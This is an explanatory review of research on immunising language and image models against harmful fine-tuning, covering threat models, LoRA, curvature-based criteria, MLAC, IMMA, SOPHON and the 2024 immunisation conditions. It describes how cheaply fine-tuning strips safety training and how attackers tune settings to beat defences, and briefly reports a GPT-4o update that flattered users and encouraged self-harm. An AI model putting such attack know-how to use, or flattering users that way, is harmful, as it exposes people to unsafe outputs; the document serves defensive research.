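# Defining immunisation of models against adversarial fine-tuning: behavioural and geometric criteria

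## Harmful fine-tuning and two ways of saying a model resists it

Model immunisation is an area of AI safety research that studies how to alter a model before its release so that people who later obtain a copy cannot easily train it to do harm. Most of these models are large language models, neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such a network consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set in stages. Pretraining on an enormous body of text gives the model its general knowledge. Safety training then teaches it to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware code. An immunised model should stay harmless even after someone with bad intentions trains it further.

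Researchers have no single accepted test of whether a model is immunised against harmful fine-tuning. Some define immunisation by what the model outputs after an attacker has fine-tuned it. Others define it by the shape of the mathematical surface that the attacker's training moves across. Understanding both definitions requires some knowledge of how people retrain released models and a little calculus.

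### Open weights

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes the term from "open source" because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. It also points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse the release.

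*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases involving OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's machines.

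The same goes for safeguards outside the model. Companies that host a model usually filter dangerous questions and answers, but a person running the weights at home can leave the filter out. That leaves only the safety the developer has trained into the weights, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the remaining risk depends largely on whether that safety training survives further training.

### Fine-tuning, full and low-rank

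Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples. In the simplest version, each example pairs a prompt with a desired response, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make that response more probable. Harmful fine-tuning deliberately trains the model towards outputs that its developer wants to prevent.

In full fine-tuning every parameter may change. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that means 175 billion numbers, and a great deal of memory to keep track of them during training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a much cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and learns a correction in the form of a product BA, where B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The layer then computes

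W₀x + BAx

in place of W₀x. The number r, the rank, can be tiny. In GPT-3 a matrix may be 12,288 entries wide and just as tall, about 151 million numbers in all, and Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. At rank two, B and A together hold 49,152 numbers. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the released model, and afterwards one can add BA into W₀ and have an ordinary model that runs at its ordinary speed. For GPT-3 the method cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for practitioners, reports a 2025 result from the company Thinking Machines Lab that LoRA, with the right settings, matches full fine-tuning at about 67% of the computation.

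None of this was designed for attackers, but it sets the price of an attack.

### Why safety training can be trained away

Safety training is itself a kind of fine-tuning, and nothing in the procedure favours the developer's examples over anyone else's. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) describes an early experiment in which researchers fine-tuned two models on explicitly harmful examples. Ten examples were enough to override many of the safeguards in both models, and the fine-tuning cost 20 cents through OpenAI's own service. The models then complied with a broad range of harmful requests, including kinds that were not among the ten examples. The researchers concluded that the training had mainly removed the guardrails from existing behaviour rather than taught new behaviour. This is consistent with the small number of examples, since ten are far too few to teach a model to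 write malware.

The experiment is old for this field, but the situation in 2026 is similar. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo state-of-the-art safety fine-tuning within dozens of training steps. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the safeguards by accident. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. If so, a definition of immunisation has to state how much attacker effort a model must withstand.

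### The threat model

A threat model is an explicit list of what the attacker wants, knows and can afford. The one most relevant here comes from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). The attacker begins with the released parameters, θ₀, and a dataset of prompts X with harmful responses Y. Training then searches for parameters θ that minimise the average loss

E[ L(M_θ(X), Y) ],

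where M_θ is the model with parameters θ and the loss L is a number measuring how far its predictions are from the responses in the data. (E stands for the average over the dataset.) The attacker takes up to T steps, and T, together with the data and computing power at hand, makes up the attack budget.

The attacker has the weights, chooses the data and every training setting, and may even alter the model's architecture or the loss. The defender can act only once, before release, and does not see which examples the attacker will use. The attacker cannot train a comparable model from scratch. Anyone who could would not need the released model, so altering it would not stop them; the 2024 paper leaves such actors to controls on computing power. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, also exclude attackers who have the resources to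 distil the model, that is, to train a new one on its outputs.

The defender defines harm by choosing a scoring function f, such as a classifier that rates how toxic a text is, and a harmfulness threshold φ, the highest acceptable score. This definition is mathematically convenient but otherwise awkward, because people disagree about what counts as harm, as the 2024 paper acknowledges.

Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor that a defender might plan for, in order of increasing resources: ordinary users, who do not modify weights; skilled developers, who work on a single machine with public tools such as LoRA; professional teams capable of full fine-tuning; and actors whose resources rival those of the model's developer. A professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the resulting model for ordinary users to download, so a defence that holds only against weak attackers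 protects little if one strong attacker does this.

### Fine-tuning as a service

A developer can instead keep the weights and sell fine-tuning as a service. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how the user uploads data, the provider trains the model on it, and the fine-tuned model stays on the provider's servers. The data may mix harmful examples with harmless ones, deliberately or by accident. The user may also choose a few settings, but the provider runs the training and can intervene at each stage.

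Microsoft, for example, screens the data uploaded to its Azure platform, fails the job if it detects harmful content above a set severity, and tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's documentation, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists 13 safety categories in which the company evaluates each fine-tuned model. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment. These checks can miss attacks, and the 20-cent experiment went through such a service. Still, the provider can refuse the data, discard the model or close the account, while a developer who has published the weights can do none of these.

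OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. According to its published timeline, organisations that had never used the service lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Researchers continue to test immunisation for both fine-tuning services and open-weight models. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) consider both a service that receives poisoned data and an attacker who trains an open-weight model on harmful data alone.

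### Loss, learning rate and curvature

Training is a walk downhill. Imagine the loss as the height of a landscape in which every position is one setting of the parameters. At each step, gradient descent computes the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry for each parameter, and moves the parameters a little way against it:

θ_new = θ − η × gradient.

The length of a step is the learning rate η times the slope, so steps are very short where the slope is close to zero. Practical training methods use the same basic step, but they estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples and often rescale it.

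With a single parameter one can work everything out by hand. Let the loss be the parabola L(θ) = ½σθ², whose lowest point is at θ = 0. Its slope at θ is σθ, and its second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, is σ everywhere. This is the curvature. One step of gradient descent gives

θ_new = θ − ησθ = (1 − ησ)θ.

Every step thus multiplies the distance from the minimum by the same factor, 1 − ησ. The distance shrinks if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive η and σ means

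η < 2/σ.

If the curvature is 20, the limit on the learning rate is 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.09, the factor is −0.8, and a walker who starts at 1 moves to −0.8, then 0.64, then −0.51, crossing the valley at each step but getting closer to the bottom. With a learning rate of 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and the walker moves to −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, getting further from the bottom at each step.

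With more parameters, the curvature depends on the direction. The Hessian is the matrix that records this curvature. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j moves. The Hessian's singular values summarise the curvature. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches vectors. The matrix turns the set of all vectors of length one into an ellipsoid (a squashed sphere), and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. For a Hessian at the bottom of a bowl, they are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, from the steepest, σ_max, to the shallowest, σ_min.

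Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give an example with two directions, of curvature 20 and 1. The loss follows a separate parabola along each direction, but both share one learning rate, and the steep direction limits how large it can be. At a learning rate of 0.09, the distance from the minimum along the steep direction falls below 1% of its starting value in 21 steps. Along the shallow direction, the distance is multiplied by 0.91 at each step and takes 49 steps to fall as far. If the steeper curvature rises to 2,000 and the other stays at 1, the learning rate has to stay below 0.001. At 0.0009, the shallow direction needs about 5,100 steps, roughly a hundred times as many as before. Rosati and colleagues state the general principle that larger curvature forces smaller stable learning rates, which require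 more steps. The ratio σ_max/σ_min, the condition number, became the basis of a definition of immunisation in 2025.

Nguyen and colleagues prove a version for any number of parameters. If the curvature in every direction, at every point, lies between two positive numbers σ_min and σ_max, a gradient descent step lowers the loss whenever the learning rate is below 2/σ_max.

The limit is less strict for real networks, whose losses are not bowls. When Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on images, the largest curvature tended to rise until it reached 2 divided by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, it climbed to 200. The loss then jumped up and down from step to step but still fell over longer stretches, whereas the parabola suggests that training should diverge. The curvature hovered at or just above the limit. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*,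 found the same inverse relation between curvature and learning rate at high learning rates across ten training methods, with a constant that depended on the method. A network's curvature is therefore a property of one point in the loss landscape, and it can change a good deal as training moves away from that point. In one of the 2021 experiments, run with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200.

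### Two kinds of criterion

A behavioural criterion for immunisation has this form:

> For every attack within the budget, measured harm stays at or below φ.

A geometric criterion has this one:

> At the released parameters, the harmful loss has property P.

The attacker tries to lower the harmful loss, which is the loss on harmful data. Depending on the definition, property P may concern the slope at θ₀, the curvature there, or the path that training takes from θ₀.

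The behavioural statement covers every attack the budget allows, meaning every combination of dataset, learning rate, training method and number of steps, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. It claims strong resistance if the budget does not limit the number of steps, and weak resistance if it does. One attack that pushes f above φ refutes the claim, but a tester who wants to support it can only run some of the attacks and report that they failed. Testing just five learning rates, four datasets and three training methods, each with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, takes 120 training runs. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive, and add that nobody yet has a general understanding of which configurations are necessary and which are redundant.

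The geometric definition does not refer to attacks. In its simplest form, where P concerns slope or curvature, the tester chooses a harmful dataset and computes a quantity once, at θ₀, without running an attack. The full Hessian of a network with 175 billion parameters would have about 3 × 10²² entries, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate its largest and smallest singular values from gradients. The result also depends on which numbers count as parameters, since an attacker who uses LoRA updates A and B rather than W₀. Because P refers to the loss rather than the model's output, a geometric definition also needs a theorem or an experiment to connect P with the harm an attacker can obtain.

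## 2022 to early 2024: resistance measured as the attacker's cost

The first researchers to work on immunisation asked how much effort a released model saves an attacker, and whether its developer can reduce that saving. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) argued that export controls, licences and restricted access all have gaps, and that access controls in particular stop working once the weights are in circulation. Their example was Llama, a language model that Meta shared only by agreement but that leaked onto a public file-sharing network. They wanted a last line of defence in the parameters themselves. The released model should be such a poor starting point for a chosen harmful task that an attacker "would rather start from scratch", but it should remain good at the tasks its developer intended.

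### Self-destructing models

Henderson and colleagues measured the saving in two currencies, data and computation. For data, suppose the attacker has a set D_n of n examples of the harmful task and may try any training procedure f from a set F, whose size roughly reflects the attack budget. Let M be the score on the harmful task after training. The saving is then

E_data(n) = max_f M(f(θ, D_n)) − max_f M(f(θ_r, D_n)),

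where θ stands for the released parameters and θ_r for random ones, so the second term is the best score an attacker could get from a network that has learned nothing. If 50 examples were enough for 85% accuracy from the released model and 70% from the random one, E_data would be 15 points. An ideal self-destructing model has an E_data of zero or less, which means that its pretraining gives the attacker no head start.

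With plenty of data, even a random network may learn the task eventually, and a pretrained model mainly saves time. For this case the paper defines

E_compute(p) = C(θ_r, p) − C(θ, p),

where C is the cost of reaching a score of p, counted in training steps, arithmetic operations or hours. Henderson and colleagues left this measure to future work and tested only E_data.

To bring E_data down they used meta-learning, which adjusts a network's starting parameters according to how well the network performs after further training. Researchers normally use it to find a starting point from which a model picks up new tasks quickly. Henderson and colleagues turned the aim round. In each round of their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), a simulated attacker takes a copy of the model, attaches an output layer for the harmful task and fine-tunes the copy for K steps. MLAC records the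 harmful loss ℓ_k after each of those steps, along with the loss ℓ_d of the uncopied model on the desired task. It then updates the uncopied model:

θ_new = θ − η × gradient of ( ℓ_d − average of ℓ_1 … ℓ_K ).

The harmful losses have a minus sign, so the step raises them while lowering the desired loss. MLAC also updates the simulated attacker's output layer and learning rate to strengthen the attack, so that the model trains against an attacker that keeps improving.

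Before measuring the loss, Henderson and colleagues also let the simulated attacker recalibrate the model's outputs. Without this step, a model could get a very high loss on a yes-or-no task by giving the wrong answer every time, but anyone who noticed could flip the answers and have a perfect classifier.

They tested MLAC on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, each labelled with the person's profession and gender. Predicting profession was the desired task. Predicting gender was the harmful one, standing in for a state's attempt to identify members of a group from what they write. The model was BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with a simple classifier on top. After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, they gave the test attacker datasets of various sizes and, for each, 50 attempts to find the best learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of layers to freeze. The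 attacker could tune these settings on the evaluation data, which favours the attack. They ran the whole search six times with different subsets of the data.

At every data size, the blocked model learned to predict gender about as well as a random network did. An older method, adversarial censoring, removes information about the harmful task from the current model without simulating fine-tuning. It had no visible effect on the attacker's results, so the simulation evidently mattered. Sixteen simulated steps were enough to bring the attacker's results close to the random network's, although real attacks in the test ran for up to 1,000 steps. The blocked model also learned to predict professions from few examples better than an ordinary BERT-tiny, but MLAC had already trained it on that task. Whether it could still learn other harmless tasks remained open.

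An E_data of zero is not enough to define immunisation, because E_data measures how much the release helps the attacker and sets no limit on the harm, whereas a harmfulness threshold φ would. The experiment by Henderson and colleagues shows the difference. In the original biographies, a random network could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. That left a pretrained model almost no room to help, so they replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their". Had they kept the original pronouns, a perfectly blocked model would have scored zero and still have given the attacker a classifier that was right nine times out of ten.

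### IMMA and the similarity gap ratio

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, brought the same idea, and the word "immunize", to text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in small steps, guided by a written prompt. A developer can erase a living painter's style from such a model by fine-tuning it to draw something else when prompted with the painter's name. Zheng and Yeh found that LoRA easily reverses this kind of erasure. They tested models from which one kind of object, such as parachutes or golf balls, had been erased. On average, an image classifier recognised the object in 1.3% of the models' pictures after erasure and 45.5% after three epochs of LoRA (three passes through the attacker's pictures).

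Earlier tools such as Glaze and MIST alter the artist's pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing, which leaves the work to the artists. IMMA leaves it to whoever releases the model. Zheng and Yeh wrote the task as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

maximise over θ: L(x_I, c; θ, φ*)

where φ* minimises over φ: L(x_A, c; θ, φ).

Here c is the concept to protect, θ the parameters that the defender changes and φ the parameters that the attacker trains (this φ is unrelated to the harmfulness threshold). The image sets x_A and x_I are separate samples of pictures of the concept. The inner problem is the attack, which finds the φ that best fits x_A. The outer problem is the defence, which finds the θ from which even that best attack does badly on x_I.

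Solving the inner problem fully in every round would take far too long, so IMMA approximates it with a single gradient step, continuing from where the simulated attacker stopped in the previous round. If the attacker and the defender share some parameters, IMMA copies the attacker's new values into θ. It then updates θ to increase the loss for x_I, changing only the cross-attention layers, where the model combines the prompt with the picture. A thousand rounds against LoRA took six minutes on one GPU. When Zheng and Yeh left out the inner problem and only maximised the loss, the model produced poor pictures of other concepts as well.

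To see whether IMMA worked, they fine-tuned two models in the same way, one with IMMA and one without, and compared the pictures after the same amount of training. They did this for eight artists' styles and ten kinds of object, with 20 pictures for the defender, 20 different ones for the attacker and 20 epochs of LoRA. They summed up the difference as the similarity gap ratio (SGR). In the general form given by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, it is

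SGR = 100 × ( U(original) − U(immunised) ) / U(original),

where U is a model's performance on the harmful task after the attacker has adapted it. For IMMA, U is the similarity between the generated pictures and reference pictures of the concept. If the original model reaches 0.80 and the immunised one 0.64, the SGR is 100 × 0.16/0.80 = 20. If the immunised model reaches 0.88, the SGR is −10, and the attacker is better off with the immunised model than with the original.

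IMMA's scores were nearly all positive, but their size depended heavily on the choice of U. For the ten objects, the average SGR was 11 when Zheng and Yeh measured similarity with CLIP and 42 when they used DINO, both neural networks that reduce a picture to a list of features. They also reported that, after three epochs of LoRA, the image classifier recognised the erased object in 2.2% of pictures from the models with IMMA, against 45.5% without it. Putting those two figures into the same formula gives an SGR of 95. In a user study, all 30 participants preferred the unprotected model's pictures for quality and likeness to the reference.

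IMMA also made the models worse at drawing the other nine objects, which SGR does not measure. Their success rate on those objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3%, and Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this drop as a limitation.

They also tested IMMA against methods that teach a model a new object from a handful of photographs. One such method, DreamBooth, fine-tunes the model to link a made-up word with the object. By the DINO measure, IMMA's average SGR against DreamBooth was 12, but it was −15 for a chair and −7 for a lighthouse. Zheng and Yeh inspected the pictures and found that DreamBooth had failed to learn either object even without IMMA. A negative score normally means that immunisation has backfired, but these two scores came from comparing failed attacks with each other.

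### SOPHON

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, April 2024) set a parallel goal for image models, called non-fine-tunable learning. Fine-tuning the protected model on a restricted task should take at least as much effort as training a new one from scratch. Like MLAC, SOPHON trains the model against simulated attackers, which take 50 steps and use a range of learning rates and batch sizes. The main experiment protected an image classifier against learning CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, the unprotected classifier reached 84.8% accuracy and the protected one 15.2%, where guessing gives 10%. A classifier trained from scratch reached 62.7%. Protection lowered the model's accuracy on its original task from 99.6% to 96.2%.

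Deng and colleagues say an attacker has achieved "partial success" if they do better than training from scratch but worse than they would with the unprotected model, which in this experiment means a result between 62.7% and 84.8%. This range is the closest thing to a pass mark in the early work, but it depends on how much data the attacker has, because more pictures would also improve the model trained from scratch.

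### What a gap leaves open

A developer cannot tell from an SGR of 20 whether a model is safe to release. Suppose the highest acceptable similarity to a protected style is 0.50. If immunisation lowers similarity from 0.80 to 0.64, the SGR is 20 but the model still fails. The SGR is also 20 if similarity falls from 0.20 to 0.16, although the original model was already acceptable.

The number of training steps is just as important. Suppose two immunised models both score 0.64 after 20 epochs, but one stays there however long the attacker continues and the other climbs to 0.80 by epoch 25. Their SGR at epoch 20 is identical. SOPHON's results for a diffusion model suggest that the second case can occur. Deng and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning to generate faces. During the attack, its loss on faces was 0.913 after one epoch, 0.892 after five, 0.750 after fifteen and 0.705 after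 twenty. The final loss was well above the 0.479 of a model trained from scratch, but it was still falling when the experiment ended.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, ran into a related problem when they trained a language model to raise the attacker's loss, the objective Henderson and colleagues had used. The model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps of the simulated attack, while the loss at later steps stayed low. MLAC's update rule allows this because it averages the harmful loss over all K steps, so an enormous loss at step one can make up for small losses later. A tester who stopped after three steps would see an excellent defence. MLAC's own test used attacks of up to 1,000 steps and is some evidence that the problem does not always arise, but it concerns one tiny classifier. Tamirisa and colleagues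 also report that both MLAC and SOPHON needed substantial changes before they could run on large language models.

The attack a defender simulates may be shorter than a real one. IMMA simulates one gradient step at a time, MLAC did well with 16 and SOPHON uses 50. Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, object that people who fine-tune models in practice run thousands of updates and so overcome defences built around short attacks. A real attacker may also use a different method from the simulated one. Zheng and Yeh immunised a model against DreamBooth and attacked it with Textual Inversion, which trains only the made-up word, and then swapped the two methods. In the sample pictures, the protection held both ways. That is encouraging, but it tests only one of the many changes of method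 open to an attacker, and Li and colleagues later tried several others.

None of these early papers specified how small the attacker's gain must be, after how many steps and against which attacks, for a model to count as immunised. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* raised this objection in February 2024, before SOPHON appeared, and cited Henderson and colleagues' work as an example that lacked a definition of a successful defence. It also preferred "immunization" to "self-destruction", because a defender may want the model to remain trainable for harmless purposes and to keep working after an attack.

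Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) took a similar view of IMMA in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. They wrote that its results were promising but that comparing images after a fixed number of fine-tuning steps had left "a precise definition of an immunized model" unclear. On their slides for the paper, they summarised the earlier notion as "Immunization ≈ Hard to finetune".

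## 2024: the four immunisation conditions

Domenic Rosati, Jan Wehner and colleagues tried to supply the missing definition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, posted in February 2024 and published that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They count a model as immunised against a harmful dataset if the model meets three conditions: resistance, stability and generalisation. A fourth condition, trainability, is optional.

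### Resistance

As in the earlier threat model, the attacker can run at most T training steps, f is the defender's measure of harm, and φ is the highest acceptable score on f. M*_t is the immunised model after t steps on the attacker's dataset, D_harmful.

Strong resistance means that harmful training never produces a harmful model, however long it continues. The paper's formula is

lim (t → ∞) f(M*_t, D_harmful) ≤ φ.

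This is slightly weaker than the verbal definition. Suppose the harm score climbs above φ at step 500 and later collapses because the model has started to produce nonsense. The limit is below φ, but the attacker can simply keep the copy from step 500. To match the words, the score has to stay at or below φ at every step:

f(M*_t, D_harmful) ≤ φ for all t.

Weak resistance allows the score to pass φ eventually, as long as this takes more steps than the attacker can afford. If t_φ is the first step at which f exceeds φ, the condition is

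t_φ > T.

Here too, the wording is a better guide than the printed formula, max_t f(M*_t, D_harmful) ≥ φ, which means only that harm reaches the threshold φ at some point.

The attacker chooses the learning rate and every other setting, so t_φ has to be the smallest number of steps over all the attacks the budget allows. A few months later, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) likewise wrote in *Representation Noising* that the defender should maximise the minimum number of steps a successful attack needs. Their version left out strong resistance. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues still treated resistance as a number of training steps.

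Strong resistance depends only on the model, while weak resistance also depends on the attacker and may stop being enough over time. Suppose a developer releases a model that withstands 1,000 fine-tuning steps because few attackers can afford more. The developer has to expect that computing will get cheaper and more attackers will be able to exceed that limit, while the released copies stay the same.

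### The harm measure and its threshold

Besides a toxicity classifier, the measure f might be a rating from another language model or the loss on D_harmful. If f is the loss, the inequality must be reversed, because a low loss means the model has learned the harmful responses well. A resistant model's loss therefore stays at or above φ.

Rosati, Wehner and their co-authors suggest two ways to set φ from an existing model's harm score. The stricter threshold is the safety-trained model's score before the attack. If that is 0.05, the immunised model must score no more than 0.05 after the attack. The looser threshold is the unprotected model's score after the same attack. If that is 0.74, an immunised model that scores 0.60 passes. They consider the looser threshold a reasonable first goal on difficult datasets, but not a real defence. It is roughly the same standard as a positive similarity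 gap ratio, the measure used for IMMA.

The stricter threshold is unsuitable when the model it is taken from already behaves harmfully. When Rosati and Wehner's group wanted to test their next defence on malicious code, they found that the original models would already write it. A threshold taken from those models would have allowed the behaviour the defence was meant to prevent.

### Stability, generalisation and trainability

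Stability means that immunisation leaves the model about as useful as before. Let g be a measure of capability, such as accuracy on exam questions, and D_ref a set of harmless reference tasks. Then

g(M*_0, D_ref) ≈ g(M_0, D_ref),

where M_0 is the original model. (The paper uses the letter f for both measures.) Without this condition, a developer could achieve resistance by releasing a model that is no good for anything. The paper sets no tolerance for "approximately" but recommends using several measures and several kinds of reference data. Both sides of the formula refer to step 0, so stability concerns the model as released and does not require it to keep working after an attack.

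Generalisation deals with the fact that defenders do not know which examples an attacker will use. They therefore have to build the defence with one dataset, D_defence, and test it with another, D_attack:

D_defence and D_attack share no examples, and M*, built with D_defence, resists training on D_attack.

In-domain generalisation means that the defender's and attacker's datasets contain the same kind of harm. For example, the defender might immunise a model with one sample of hate speech, and the attacker might train it on another. In cross-domain generalisation, the datasets contain different kinds of harm. Immunising a model against hate speech would then also protect it against training on phishing messages. The paper suggests that different harms may have enough in common for this to work, but leaves the question to experiment.

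Trainability means that people can still fine-tune the immunised model for harmless purposes. With g now standing for the loss on a harmless dataset, the condition is

min g(M*_t₁, D_harmless) ≈ min g(M_t₂, D_harmless), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε.

After t₁ training steps, the immunised model should reach about the same lowest loss as the original model reaches after t₂ steps, where t₁ and t₂ may differ by at most a small number ε.

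This condition is optional because a model that nobody can retrain is no less safe. Requiring it might also rule out some promising defences. The paper's candidates for strong resistance include encrypting the weights or transforming them irreversibly, which may prevent all training, harmful or not. The paper does not settle whether strong resistance is possible only for such "unadaptable" models. But many developers publish weights so that others can adapt them, and Rosati, Wehner and their co-authors expect that untrainable models would also increase the pressure to release unprotected ones.

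Later researchers tend to treat trainability as part of the definition. Li and colleagues, writing in November 2026, list three requirements for an immunised model: it keeps its original performance, an attacker cannot turn it into a useful harmful model by any feasible method, and harmless users can still adapt it, ideally as well as they could the original. Their second requirement also covers the attacker's choice of data, so they need no separate condition for generalisation. But they ask only for "low performance" on the harmful task and set no threshold. Nguyen and colleagues also test trainability, along with resistance and general usefulness.

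### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has two candidate models, A and B, and sets φ at 0.2. A tester fine-tunes both on harmful data that the developer did not use and records their harm scores:

| Training steps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

If the developer can also prove that A's score never rises above 0.15, whatever the attack, then A is strongly resistant. Without that proof, the table shows only that A withstood 10,000 steps of one attack.

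If the scores rise steadily, B withstands 1,000 steps of this attack but not 10,000. The table does not show whether B withstands 5,000, because it could have crossed the threshold anywhere between the last two measurements. If the tester doubles the learning rate and B reaches 0.25 within 1,000 steps, then B is not even weakly resistant for a budget of 1,000 steps, since a real attacker could make the same change.

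Suppose the original model answers 70% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, B answers 69% and A answers 45%. Despite the proof, A fails the stability condition and so does not count as immunised, although it looks like the safer model to release.

A and B can also differ in trainability. Suppose the original model learns to summarise medical notes in 500 steps, B needs 530, and A has still not learned after 10,000. With ε set at 50, B passes and A fails. If A met every other condition, it would count as immunised under the 2024 definition but not under the one Li and colleagues use.

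The verdicts also depend on φ. At 0.1 instead of 0.2, A would fail by step 10,000 and B by step 1,000.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured a crossing point of this kind in real models, counting tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) instead of steps. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed medical documents from the pretraining data. For some models, they also interrupted pretraining every 50 steps to take one step that raised the loss on medical text. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on other medical papers matched that of a model pretrained on all the data. For each model, they reported the learning rate and schedule that needed the fewest tokens, which is similar to the definition's minimum over attacks.

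At about a billion parameters, the model with filtered data alone caught up after 0.10 million tokens. The model with the additional steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. An attacker limited to one million tokens would therefore succeed against the first model but not the second. However, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and every model in the study eventually caught up. The second model therefore shows weak resistance, and only to attackers limited to very few tokens.

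### What a test should cover, and a first attempt

According to *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, a convincing test of weak resistance should vary the learning rate, the amount of data, the training objective and the training method, including methods that need little compute, such as LoRA. It should also allow for attackers who know how the defence works, and researchers should report which attacks the defence does not stop. Rosati, Wehner and their co-authors recommend attack datasets of at least 10,000 examples, a typical size for fine-tuning language models, and harm measures that others have checked against human judgement.

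The paper also recommends testing trainability on tasks that the original model does badly before training, so that there is something to learn. It recommends checking that immunisation has not made the model easier to trick with cleverly worded prompts, or so cautious that it refuses everything.

An appendix to the paper tries the conditions out on Llama 2 Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta with seven billion parameters. The researchers took 300 harmful questions with harmful answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and kept another 80 questions for testing. They had the original model write refusals to the harmful questions and then trained the model to minimise

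loss on refusals − 0.1 × loss on harmful answers.

The minus sign makes the harmful answers less probable, while the first term keeps the refusals likely. They then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the resulting model on the harmful answers for one pass through the data (75 steps).

GPT-4 rated the answers to the test questions from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). After the attack, the immunised model averaged 1.22, the same as the original model before any attack, so it met the stricter of the two thresholds. To test stability, the researchers measured the loss on 100 English texts of the kind the model had probably seen in pretraining. They report that immunisation preserved stability on this set, where the original model's loss was 3.87. They tested trainability with ViGGO, a task in which the model turns a sentence about a video game into a structured list of facts, and the immunised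 model could not learn it.

GPT-4 rated the immunised model's output harmless, at 1.22, because the output had become gibberish. Asked how to clog someone's toilet, the model politely refused before the attack. After 25 steps of the attack it gave no answer, and after 50 it produced strings of common words such as "a in and this is the one". None of the four conditions rules out this outcome, because the stability condition applies only before the attack.

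The researchers say that their experiment is too weak to establish either kind of resistance. Seventy-five steps is a very small budget. The defender and the attacker also appear to have used the same 300 examples, so only the test questions were new. The result also depended on the learning rate. The researchers tried four values, and training produced harmful behaviour at the highest, which was only a quarter above the one in the main experiment. They concluded that the defence was not suitable even as a baseline.

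In *Representation Noising*, Rosati and colleagues tested the same type of defence again on the same model, using 1,000 harmful examples and the learning rate from the original demonstration. A classifier gave the defended model a harm score of 0.77 and the undefended model 0.74.

### Curvature as a possible source of guarantees

The 2024 paper says that a proof of strong resistance would have to come from theory. It suggests that guarantees might come from work on the curvature of the loss landscape in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (Achille, Mbeng and Soatto, 2018). Achille, Mbeng and Soatto wanted to predict, without running the training, how long a network that had learned one task would take to learn another, and did not have attackers in mind.

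Because ordinary training works in small batches, the walk downhill is a little random. Achille and colleagues treat it like the motion of a particle that noise keeps pushing about. The probability of getting from parameters w₀ to parameters w_f in a given time is then a product of two factors:

exp( −[U(w_f) − U(w₀)] / 2D ) × (a sum over all paths from w₀ to w_f).

U is the loss on the new task plus a penalty for large weights, and D is the amount of noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The first factor depends only on how much lower U is at the destination than at the start. The second, called reachability, adds up the possible routes, giving more weight to the likelier ones, and depends on the slope and curvature along them. A solution can therefore have a much lower U than the starting point and still be practically out of reach, because hardly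 any likely route leads to it.

To make the formula easier to use, Achille and colleagues approximate the effect of the surrounding landscape by replacing the loss with an effective one,

U + D log |H|,

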